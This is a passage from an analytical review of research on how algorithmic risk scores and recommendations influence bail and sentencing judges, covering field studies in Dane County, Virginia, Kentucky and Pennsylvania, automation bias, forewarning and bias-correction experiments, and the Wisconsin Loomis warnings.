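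They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the rough calculation has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the PSA preventing nine errors in every 100 cases to it causing five. Their method adjusts for the characteristics of each case, which should narrow that range somewhat. They also had only about 40% of the trial's cases. "No significant change" means that any effect was too small for them to detect.

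The judge would probably not have done better by following the PSA every time. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, far more often than the judge required it, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Whether that makes the PSA worse overall depends on how one weighs the two errors. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed date. Below that, the data don't show which was better. The most useful policy they found was to show the PSA only for people with several high scores, which would have prevented only about one error in every 100 cases.

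### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for two groups of offenders. The guidelines recommended diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison, for nonviolent offenders with low scores. For sex offenders with high scores, they raised the upper end of the recommended range. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just above and below the cutoffs, much as Albright did in Kentucky.

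Risk scores clearly affected sentencing. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders for whom the guidelines recommended diversion.

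Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with others who weren't, before and after the change. Low-scoring offenders served less time and high-scoring offenders served more. As in Dane County, these shifts cancelled out, so the overall use of jail and prison for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. If the scores had helped judges lock up the offenders most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen, but there was no robust evidence that it did.

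Judges' treatment of young offenders explains part of this. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people received high risk scores. But judges had long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they continued to. The scores raised the probability of incarceration for offenders under 23 by about 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

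A judge who overrides the tool may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still choose probation, because the law traditionally holds young people less responsible for what they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use the term "omitted payoff problem" for cases like this, where the judge cares about things that the tool doesn't predict. A researcher who evaluated Virginia's judges only on reoffending would wrongly count these overrides as prediction mistakes, when the judges were pursuing a different and legitimate aim.

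The influence of the scores also faded over the years, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful. This counts against the fear that judges become more dependent on a tool as they get used to it. Judges may have learned from experience that the scores gave them little information, which would be the kind of awareness courts hope for. Reoffending was hard to predict, and even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in it. But judges may simply have lost interest, and the sentencing data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

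The new guidelines authorised only longer sentences for sex offenders, yet their sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political blame for leniency. Many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have. These accounts give some direct support for the role of blame, which elsewhere rests mostly on theory. But judges could also have concluded from the scores that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

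### Who benefits from the same information

A score can also change how a judge views the other facts in a case. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to sentence a defendant in a written case to probation, jail or prison. They randomly assigned each judge to one of four versions of the case, which differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information.

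The risk information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. Skeem and colleagues think this happened because poverty makes a past crime seem less blameworthy to judges but a future crime seem more likely. Poverty therefore counts in the defendant's favour when judges are thinking mainly about blame, but against the defendant when a risk assessment draws their attention to the future.

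If this is right, questioning the score's accuracy would not protect a poor defendant. The judge could give the score the weight it deserves and still treat the defendant's poverty more harshly because the score had made risk the main issue. Measuring how often judges agree with the score would also miss this effect, since the risk information changed how the judge interpreted a fact already in the file.

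Each judge in this experiment decided one fictitious case on paper, so we can't tell from it how large the effect would be in court. Stevenson and Doleac found something comparable in Virginia's records. Racial disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the scores, partly because judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that scores widened racial disparities, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants.

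### Overriding advice and ignoring it

Overrides are common in all these courts, which suggests that judges are thinking for themselves, but whether overrides improve decisions depends on the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 bail judges who could override a tool's recommendations. Because the court assigned cases at random, the researchers could compare each judge's results with what the tool would have achieved, and they found that some judges did better.

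To find out what those judges were doing differently, the researchers collected additional details from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless and what the pretrial officer had recommended. The judges who outperformed the tool were much less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the tool were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict future trouble particularly well. Both groups used information outside the tool, but only the better-performing judges chose information that was useful. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 62 judges.

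A general reminder that the tool makes mistakes would presumably encourage both the better judges and the others to override it more often. That would help defendants who appeared before the better judges, but it could hurt a defendant with an out-of-state address who appeared before one of the others.

Judges in Pennsylvania tended to overlook their risk assessment tool rather than override it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people there, including 15 criminal court judges, about the tool, which the state introduced at sentencing in July 2020. It calculates a risk score from 0 to 18, but after years of public criticism the state's sentencing commission decided not to show judges the score. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, the judge's form said "Additional Information", which was a suggestion to order a background report before sentencing. For everyone else,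 it said "NA".

Only two of the 15 judges consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember it changing their decision about whether to order a report. The commission's figures show no change in how often judges ordered reports. Several judges did not know where on the form to look. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they didn't believe their county used such a tool.

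Other judges had better reasons. In many counties, judges learned nothing from the background report that they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant, and it could take 60 days or more to arrive, which kept some defendants in jail that much longer. Some judges objected to risk tools in general, including one who had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Most wanted more data at sentencing, but not the data this tool provided. Pruss concludes that the tool failed less because judges distrusted algorithms than because of counties' settled habits about background reports, the commission's changes to the tool and poor communication with judges.

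Only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to take part, and she thinks those who did probably knew more about risk tools than most. If so, use was probably even lower among the judges who declined. But the Pennsylvania judges never saw a risk score, so they are weak evidence that judges can resist one. It is also unclear whether they showed algorithm aversion, since a prompt to order an unhelpful report may have deserved no more weight than they gave it.

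### Does this rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this literature that risk tools have had "at most, very modest" effects and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite the frequent overrides, the fading influence in Virginia and the Dane County trial, which they describe as reasonably powered with a null result. They think this should ease fears of automation bias.

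The claim about modest effects fits reoffending and missed court dates much better than it fits judges' decisions. A fall of 13 points in signature bonds at one score level, or sentences 23% shorter for scoring just below a cutoff, matters a good deal to the people concerned. The review's reference list also leaves out Albright's study, in which Kentucky's recommendation raised lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line, and the experiment by Skeem and colleagues. (It leaves out Pruss too, whose findings would have supported it.)

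The review also describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies as showing "small reductions" in incarceration after courts adopted risk tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. At that ratio, a court that had been incarcerating 50% of defendants would incarcerate 39%, which is not obviously a small reduction. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the estimate may well be wrong.

The claim about over-reliance is harder to defend, because error rates can stay the same even when there is a lot of automation bias. In a hypothetical example, a judge decides 100 cases with a tool whose advice is right in 80 and wrong in 20. The advice lowers the judge's error rate by 5 percentage points when it is right and raises it by 20 points when it is wrong. On average, it prevents four errors and causes four, so the overall error rate does not change.

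| Hypothetical cases | Errors without advice | Errors with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 with right advice | 16 (20%) | 12 (15%) |
| 20 with wrong advice | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) |
| All 100 | 24 | 24 |

A trial that compared only the totals would show no effect, even though wrong advice led the judge to make four mistakes. Those mistakes are automation bias if the case files contained enough information to show that the advice was wrong. The totals also hide the fact that the advice harmed four people and helped four different people.

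The judge's agreement with the tool rises in this example too. For a yes/no decision, agreeing with right advice is a correct decision and agreeing with wrong advice is an error. The judge agreed with the tool in 72 cases without advice (64 correct decisions and 8 errors) and in 80 cases with it (68 and 12). Half of the extra agreement was with wrong advice. That has to be so whenever agreement rises and the error rate stays the same, because every additional error must balance an additional correct decision. More generally:

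extra agreement with wrong advice = (rise in agreement + change in error rate) / 2

In the example, this is (8 + 0) / 2, or 4 cases in 100. In Dane County, agreement rose by 5.6 points and errors about new crimes fell by roughly 1.7 points, which gives about 1.9. So judges agreed with the PSA in 5.6 more cases per 100, and the best guess is that the PSA was right in 3.7 of them and wrong in 1.9. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the true figure for wrong advice could be as low as zero or as high as 5 or 6. If the error rate truly didn't change, as the review assumes, half of the added agreement was with advice that turned out to be wrong.

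This still doesn't prove automation bias. "Wrong" here only means that someone committed a crime after the PSA recommended a signature bond, or would have stayed out of trouble after it recommended cash bail. The judge often could not have known this at the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether, in cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, the printout made the judge less likely to release people who would have stayed out of trouble. They found no significant change, but with about 340 cases in each group, they would probably have missed a change smaller than about 7 percentage points.

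The best field evidence on how judges respond to mistaken recommendations is still the Maryland study of miscalculated sentencing guidelines, which found that the errors changed sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite it as evidence that judges are prone to anchoring, but they don't mention it when discussing over-reliance, presumably because people rather than software made the calculations. However, a judge who follows a miscalculated number from a clerk might well follow one from a computer.

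Frequent overrides don't show whether judges catch a tool's bad advice. A judge who rejects 30% of its recommendations could still be accepting most of the bad ones. Overrides are reassuring only if they occur mostly in cases where the advice is wrong, and court records seldom show which cases those are.

The review is also deliberately narrow. It covers predictive tools, overwhelmingly in American courts, and leaves out software that finds legal sources or generates documents. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that they did not search the literature exhaustively. Their conclusion is a fair reading of how simple scores have affected reoffending and missed court dates, but it gives no reason to expect that a generative assistant, which supplies arguments and selects the facts judges read, will influence judges as little.

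### How many cases carry a score

The Dane County trial may also have measured the wrong quantity. Its analysts assumed that showing the PSA in one case didn't affect the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu doubt this, because people like to decide similar cases in similar ways. A judge who has a score in only half of all cases might find it simpler to ignore scores, but might rely on them if every file had one.

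They describe this with a simple model. Take only the cases in which the judge's own view differs from the tool's recommendation, and let the judge switch to the recommendation with probability

b + a × (share of earlier cases that carried a score)

b is the judge's basic willingness to follow the tool, and a measures how much regular exposure adds to it. If a is zero, the trial's estimate is correct for any level of use. If a is large, a trial that shows scores in half of the cases understates their effect if the court used them in every case.

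In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the PSA in about 30% of cases without the printout. The printout reduced that by 5.6 percentage points, or a little under a fifth. If b were zero, the judge's willingness to switch would depend entirely on exposure, and providing scores in every case would double the effect, raising agreement by about 11 points. That is an extreme assumption, and nobody has measured a or b for any judge.

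Other versions of the model make different predictions. A judge may be able to act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings. Using the tool in every case would double the number of warnings, so the judge would respond to a smaller share of them, and the trial would have overstated the effect. Alternatively, a judge may lose trust in the tool as its mistakes accumulate.

In a bail court, that loss of trust would come mainly from the tool's lenient mistakes. A judge can find out that a defendant the tool called low-risk committed a crime after release, but will hardly ever find out that a defendant jailed as high-risk would have been harmless, which is also why researchers can't count errors there. Experience could therefore teach judges that the tool is too lenient, even if most of its mistakes are too harsh.

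Imai and colleagues checked whether scores in earlier cases affected later ones and found no sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the kind of effect they describe, because it checked whether the order of the cases mattered, and the judge saw scores in about half of the cases whatever their order. When they simulated other arrangements with the Dane County data, the estimated effect changed by up to ten times for some groups, such as non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. The simulations assumed that the model is right, so they can't confirm it, but they show how far off the estimates could be if it is.

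To test the model, a court would have to randomise judges as well as cases, giving some judges scores in every case and others in none. The Virginia and Kentucky studies avoid part of the problem because the advice applied to every eligible case. The scores' influence still faded in Virginia, which fits a loss of trust better than the idea that exposure makes judges rely on scores more.

In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. If exposure matters as much as Raji and Liu suspect, commissioners should have started agreeing with the PSA more often from that month. But the pandemic disrupted courts soon afterwards, which would make a before-and-after comparison hard to interpret.

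## Why knowing about the influence could make a judge more critical

Courts hope that judges who know software can influence them will be harder to influence. Take the judge in the earlier sentencing example, who would give 24 months unaided, sees a recommendation of 36 and settles on 30. For awareness to undo that shift, the judge has to:

1. learn that the software can persuade people;
2. notice that it has done so in this case;
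3. want to resist it;
4. work out what the sentence would have been without it.

The list closely resembles one that the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke drew up in 1994 for removing an unwanted influence from a judgement. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) summarises their conditions: people must know that the bias has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to change it. Lack of control is rarely the obstacle in sentencing, because the judge can choose a different sentence.

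Awareness might also help before the judge's view shifts, if it makes the judge check the recommendation against the file. Checking differs from correcting a judgement afterwards, and a warning could prompt one without the other.

### Three things a judge might be aware of

A judge may know that the system makes errors, for example that its risk scores often rank people wrongly. A judge may also know that people tend to rely too much on such systems. Or a judge may know that their own judgement has just shifted, for example from a sentence of 24 months to one of 30. Judges can learn the first two from a training course, but not how their own judgement shifted in a particular hearing.

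Knowing that a system makes errors doesn't always stop people from following it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow the system without looking at contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. The paper describes operators of the American Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq War who had noticed that some of its displays were wrong but still accepted its classification of friendly aircraft as threats, and three aircrew died. The operators presumably had far less time to think than a judge has.

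How much knowing a system's error rate helps depends on why people over-rely on it. If they follow the system because they think it is better than they are, learning its error rate should make them more careful. If they follow it to save effort, learning the error rate should help less, because checking still takes just as much effort. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research by Skitka and colleagues that supports both explanations. Belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether people followed bad advice when the contrary evidence was easy to see. When people had to search for the evidence, attention and effort seemed to matter much more. A judge who learns the error rate might therefore be quicker to reject a "low risk" label that conflicts with the police affidavit, but no more likely to search a 300-page file for two missing emails.

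### How a warning could produce resistance

Forewarning means telling people, before they receive a message, that it may influence them. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined the results of many forewarning experiments and concluded that warned people generally resist the message when it arrives. Benoit's earlier review of 12 studies found an average correlation of 0.18 between receiving a warning and being less persuaded. For warned and unwarned groups of equal size, that is a modest difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation.

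One explanation is counter-arguing, in which people think of objections to the message and reasons for the view they already hold. Another is reactance, a theory Brehm proposed in 1966, in which people push back because they feel someone is threatening their freedom to decide. Counter-arguing takes thought, and people can start before the message arrives only if they know what it will claim. Reactance requires neither thought nor that knowledge. For example, a judge who is told that the software will recommend 36 months can prepare reasons against that sentence. If the judge is told only that the software may influence them, they have nothing to argue against yet but may still resent the attempt.

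Neither process necessarily makes a judge more accurate. Counter-arguing is one-sided because people look for reasons to reject the message and keep their own opinion. A judge who reacts against a threat to judicial freedom could reject a good recommendation as readily as a bad one.

The experiments also differ from court in that they used messages that contradicted opinions people already held, whereas a bail judge who gets the printout at the start of a hearing usually has no prior opinion of the defendant to protect. Wood and Quinn found that a warning could shift people's opinions towards the message before they heard it if the topic didn't matter much to them. They think people do this to avoid feeling gullible later. But this early agreement seems to disappear once the message arrives, so it should matter little to a judge who sees the recommendation soon after the warning.

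Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argue that consumers learn about marketers' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to decide how to respond to persuasion. Judges can do something similar with lawyers, whose motives they know, but a risk score or an AI memo has no obvious advocate to distrust. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, still describe persuasion knowledge as consumers' knowledge about marketing, so applying it to judges and software is an extrapolation.

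People also don't always use the knowledge they have. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of notes on marketing research, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that whether people infer a persuasive motive depends on how easily the idea comes to mind and how much spare mental capacity they have. The Kentucky judges who set bail over the phone in a few minutes probably had little spare capacity.

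### Noticing a shift in one's own judgement

People readily see bias in others while denying it in themselves, a pattern known as the bias blind spot. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that vanity only partly explains this. In their account, people also feel that they see things as they really are (naive realism), so when someone disagrees with them, they look for whatever has distorted that person's view. When they check themselves for bias, they examine their thoughts, find sound reasons for their decisions, and feel reassured.

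A judge who has settled on 30 months could miss the software's influence because the facts an anchor brings to mind are legitimate reasons for a sentence.

An experiment by Wilson and colleagues shows how far a warning can fall short. They asked 408 students, all of whom said they knew little about the subject, to estimate how many doctors the local phone book listed. Before estimating, most of the students copied down an ID number and said whether the number of doctors was higher or lower than it. Seven groups were also warned that a number in one's head can affect later answers. The researchers varied the warning's content and timing.

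Students who saw no ID number guessed 219 doctors on average. Every group that saw one guessed significantly more, and no group that received a warning did significantly better than the group that saw the number without one. The warnings mainly changed what students believed about other people. On a scale where 5 meant "no effect", they rated the number's influence at 5.53 on others and 5.23 on themselves. Those who reported no effect on themselves still guessed 365 doctors on average, so they were unaware of the shift in their own answers.

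The students did have some insight. Those who reported more influence tended to give higher estimates, although the correlation was only 0.26. Green and Chen's participants could also tell roughly how much the risk tool had influenced them. People may therefore notice a visible recommendation more easily than an arbitrary number, but estimating how much it affected them is harder.

Judges know far more about sentencing than these students knew about doctors, and knowledge sometimes helps. In another experiment by Wilson and colleagues, an arbitrary number had no effect on students who said they knew how many countries belonged to the United Nations, presumably because they could recall an answer. But a judge can't recall the correct sentence for a new defendant, which may be why experience made Englich's judges more certain without reducing their bias.

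Judges' descriptions of how they use software are also an uncertain guide to its influence. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, reports that some judges claimed to focus on the details of the case, but also said that they reviewed the scores before making a final decision and often deferred to them. These judges were aware of deferring, but their answers suggest that a judge who claims to decide on the facts can be giving an incomplete account. The researchers add that the PSA could also influence judges in ways they don't recognise, which interviews can't confirm or rule out.

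### Wanting to resist

Judges have reason to resist the software's influence because independent judgement is central to their job. Reactance theory predicts that those who see the software as a threat to their discretion will resist it. The Pennsylvania judge who told Pruss they were not elected as a robot seems to be an example.

But professional identity can also make judges more receptive. In *Judging AI*, a dissertation, Fine (2025) randomly assigned judges to read a message saying AI would enhance their professional role, a message emphasising efficiency, or a neutral message. Judges who read the first message reported more trust in AI and more willingness to adopt it than those in the other groups. In their comments, some judges worried about bias and the erosion of judicial discretion. The same pride in the job could therefore lead a judge to resist software that seems to replace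 judges but welcome software that seems to make them better. Fine measured attitudes and intentions, so it is unclear whether the messages would change how a judge handles an actual recommendation.

A judge who wants to resist the system's influence may still have reasons to follow its recommendation. Departing from it can bring blame if the decision goes wrong, and checking it takes time.

Even a strong wish to be accurate may not prevent bias. Wilson and colleagues told some students that the most accurate estimate of the number of doctors would win a dinner for two, and told others that the prize depended on a later question. The arbitrary number influenced both groups about equally. Yet students whose doctor estimate could win the prize thought the number had affected them less than it affected other people, while the rest thought it had affected them more. Only 22 students gave these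 ratings, so the difference is tentative. It raises the possibility that trying harder will make a conscientious judge feel more objective without reducing the bias.

### Working out the unaided decision

Suppose the judge has noticed the software's pull and wants to remove it. The result depends on how large the judge thinks the pull was:

corrected sentence = unaided sentence + actual pull − believed pull

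If an AI recommendation raises a judge's sentence from 24 months to 30, its actual influence is 6 months. A judge who thinks it was 2 months and subtracts that from 30 gives 28, and one who thinks it was 10 gives 20. Both have responded to the warning, but both are still four months away from the sentence they would have given unaided. A judge who thinks the influence was more than 12 months, twice its real size, ends up further from 24 than a judge who makes no correction.

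A correction may not change a yes/no decision. Say a score raises a bail judge's estimate of risk from 45% to 55%, and the judge detains people above 50%. If the judge takes off 2 points, the estimate is still 53% and the defendant stays in jail.

Petty and Wegener's flexible correction model explains why the size of the correction can be so far off. According to *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), people correct for the bias they believe is present, using their own theory of its direction and size. The phone book experiment fits this model. When the researchers wrongly told students that large numbers lower people's estimates, the students estimated an average of 641 doctors. Three groups that got the correct information before making the comparison averaged between 487 and 539. The students adjusted in the direction the warning implied, whether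 or not it was true.

In earlier research, awareness of a bias sometimes removed it, sometimes led to too little or too much correction, and sometimes changed nothing, according to Wilson and Brekke's review, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010). In some of the studies, researchers first got people thinking about a trait such as kindness, which normally makes them rate a stranger as kinder. People who realised that the thought had an arbitrary source often overcorrected and rated the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would have.

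Petty and colleagues produced a similar reversal with persuasive messages. In their first experiment, 120 students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. The speaker had either praised their university or insulted it compared with its rival, Michigan. Students given no special instructions were more favourable to the exams when they liked the speaker. When the researchers told students not to let their opinion of the speaker affect their judgement, the difference disappeared and even slightly reversed.

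A second experiment, with only 56 students, suggests that people will correct for a bias they don't have. Some students learned that the exams might begin the following year, which gave them a reason to read carefully. These students were about equally favourable whoever gave the speech, but when instructed to correct, they were more favourable if they disliked the speaker. After a warning, a judge who had already weighed a recommendation properly could make the same mistake by taking a few months off a sentence to correct for an influence that didn't exist.

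Midway through the study, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team. Petty and colleagues analysed the sessions after the game separately and found that the instruction no longer had any effect. Students in those sessions reported making little effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, perhaps because they considered their dislike justified. A Kentucky judge who regarded the legislature's bail recommendation as legitimate would have had a similar reason not to correct for it.

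### More suspicion or better discrimination

Even a perfect correction only takes the judge back to the unaided decision, which may be wrong. Suppose a judge would have chosen 24 months alone, having overlooked a conviction. The software recommended 36 months partly because of that conviction, and 30 months is a fair sentence once the judge takes it into account. A judge who removes all of the software's influence returns to 24 months, a sentence that doesn't account for the conviction.

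A warning could make judges follow advice less often without making them any better at recognising which advice is wrong. Consider a hypothetical judge who receives 100 yes/no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| Hypothetical judge | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Errors in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a warning | 90% | 60% | 20 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 50% | 26 |
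| Better at discriminating | 90% | 40% | 16 |

A judge who becomes more suspicious of all the software's advice accepts less wrong advice but makes more errors overall, because most of the advice was right. A judge who gets better at telling right advice from wrong also follows the software less often, so a fall in the overall rate of agreement doesn't show which change has occurred.

Petty and colleagues' first experiment distinguishes correcting for a speaker's influence from evaluating the arguments more critically. Half of the students read strong arguments for the exams, such as evidence of higher starting salaries for graduates, and half read weak ones, such as the claim that exams motivate students by making them anxious. Students found the strong arguments more persuasive. The instruction to correct changed how they allowed for the speaker, but it did not increase this difference,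 so it did not make them more sensitive to the quality of the arguments. The students had already read the speech when they received the instruction, and an earlier warning might have made them read more critically.

Two studies of clinicians, both described by Barot, show how suspicion can fail to improve professional decisions. Gaube and colleagues found that the more expert doctors rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but the quality of the advice still affected their diagnoses, whether they believed it came from AI or from a person. Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians who were more familiar with machine-learning systems were less likely to follow a treatment recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers did not assign clinicians to be familiar with these systems, so something else about them may explain the difference. But if judges became less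 likely to follow any AI recommendation after a training course, a court could easily mistake their general reluctance for better judgement.

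## Tests of warnings given to decision makers

The best-known warning about a decision-support system comes from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. In 2016 the court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, on condition that the report containing the scores also listed the tool's limitations. It expected the list to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. Researchers have since tested whether such warnings help people do this, but they have not tested them on judges.

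### The warning in the Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three of the tool's scales (Bradley, 2016, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, opinion of the court). The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and sentenced him to a total of 11 years on the two charges, six of them in confinement.

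Loomis argued that the use of the score had denied him due process, partly because the formula was secret and partly because the score described a group of offenders instead of him. The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use the score. A judge may use COMPAS as one factor in diverting a low-risk offender from prison, in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision, and in setting the conditions of supervision. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These rules are hard to apply together because diverting an offender from prison is a decision about imprisonment, so the score may be a factor in that decision but may not determine it.

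The court also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to list those limits and five cautions:

- The supplier does not disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, no study has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
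- Its developers intended it for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

To justify the list, Bradley quotes a law article by Cecelia Klingele, who argued that people in criminal justice are likely to misuse risk tools unless they fully understand the tools' limits. The court said it would heed her argument.

All five cautions concern the tool. None mentions that people tend to over-rely on scores, or that this score may already have shifted the judge's view. The cautions are also hard to act on, because only the one about minority offenders suggests the direction of an error, and none gives its size. The opinion mentions studies that put COMPAS's predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73, but the required list contains no figures.

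*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds a contradiction in the ruling. The court praised risk tools for their potential to improve outcomes, yet it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. A risk tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them. The paper concludes that the court eased its own concerns about risk tools without reducing the harm they do. That conclusion doesn't follow from the contradiction alone, because a warned judge might let accurate scores change a sentence and disregard inaccurate ones. Experiments are needed to test whether warnings have that effect.

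The trial judge had already received a warning, in the report on Loomis, that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. He still named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. He later explained that he had used the score only to corroborate his findings and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may have been right, since Loomis had a long record. But he was judging what he would have done without the score, and the phone book experiment suggests that people make such judgments unreliably.

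Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wanted judges to do more than read a list. In a separate opinion, she wrote that a judge who considers such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

### When a warning reduces errors

As the earlier example of a more suspicious judge showed, a warning that makes people follow less advice can add errors if most of the advice is right. For yes/no decisions,

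change in errors = R × (fall in following right advice) − W × (fall in following wrong advice)

where R and W are the shares of advice that are right and wrong. In one set of Florida cases, COMPAS predicted correctly for about 65% of defendants, so R is 0.65 and W is 0.35. Suppose a warning makes people follow right advice 10 percentage points less often and wrong advice 15 points less often. They have become better at telling the two apart, but they make more mistakes overall: 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 15 is an increase of about 1.3 errors per 100 cases. To break even, the fall for wrong advice would have to be nearly twice the fall for right advice (0.65 / 0.35 ≈ 1.9).

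This treats all errors as equally bad, though a court might accept more errors in total if the warning prevented enough wrongful detentions.

### The Wisconsin warnings and people with jury experience

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution on 878 American lay people with jury experience. The experiment used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants had a machine's prediction to help them estimate the chance of reoffending and decide whether to grant bail.

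The Wisconsin warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Many estimates may have shifted too little to change the decision. A court that warned its judges and then surveyed them might find that they had become more doubtful about the scores, and wrongly assume that their orders had changed too.

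The researchers tried to make the warnings more effective. They rewrote the court's rather legalistic language in plain words. They also told participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were, a kind of information missing from the Wisconsin list. Neither change made much difference. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes did not help either, whether the machine predicted crime in general or violent crime.

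Another possible explanation was that participants had already committed themselves, because in the basic version they decided each case before seeing the machine's prediction. The prediction may then have had little influence for a warning to remove. The researchers therefore also tested the warnings on people who had made no prior decision, as judges usually haven't when they receive a report. The warnings still did not affect bail decisions.

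Participants responded only when the researchers gave them stronger reasons to care. Telling them whether they had been right and paying them for accuracy had a small and statistically weak effect. Adding strong graphical warnings made the effect clearer, and participants followed the machine's advice less. But they rejected it more when it was closer to the truth. By the formula, if people followed right advice 10 percentage points less often and wrong advice only 5 points less often, they would make almost five more errors per 100 cases.

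That last result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that strong warnings make people worse at judging advice. It comes from one of several versions of the experiment, and that version combined feedback, money and graphics, so the graphics may not be responsible. The main finding, that bail decisions stayed the same, has better support because it held under several versions of the warning. But with 878 people spread over that many versions, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

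### A disclaimer and an altered score

Other researchers tested only one of the Wisconsin cautions, on 225 American online workers. Each worker read 40 profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The profiles gave the defendant's sex, race, age, charge and criminal record. A third of the workers saw only the profiles, a third also saw the COMPAS scores, and a third saw the profiles and scores with the caution about minority offenders printed below each score. Workers earned a bonus if they were right more than 65% of the time.

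| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, COMPAS score and caution | 53.5% |

The difference between the two groups that received scores could easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the caution. Some had ignored the scores, some had relied on them heavily, and others had used them as a starting point or to confirm their own view. The researchers point to evidence that people often skim disclaimers.

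A successful warning is hard to define here because COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and participants would have done much better by copying it. On average they relied on it too little, so a caution that made them more suspicious of it could have lowered their accuracy further. The comparison also measured only how often participants' predictions were correct, not how often they agreed with COMPAS, so it can't show whether the caution made them follow the scores less.

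A follow-up experiment shows that the scores did influence participants, though the table might suggest otherwise. The researchers used the same 40 defendants but altered their scores, which run from 1 to 10. One group saw scores up to three points too low, and the other saw scores up to three points too high. The risk scores that participants then gave averaged 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised scores.

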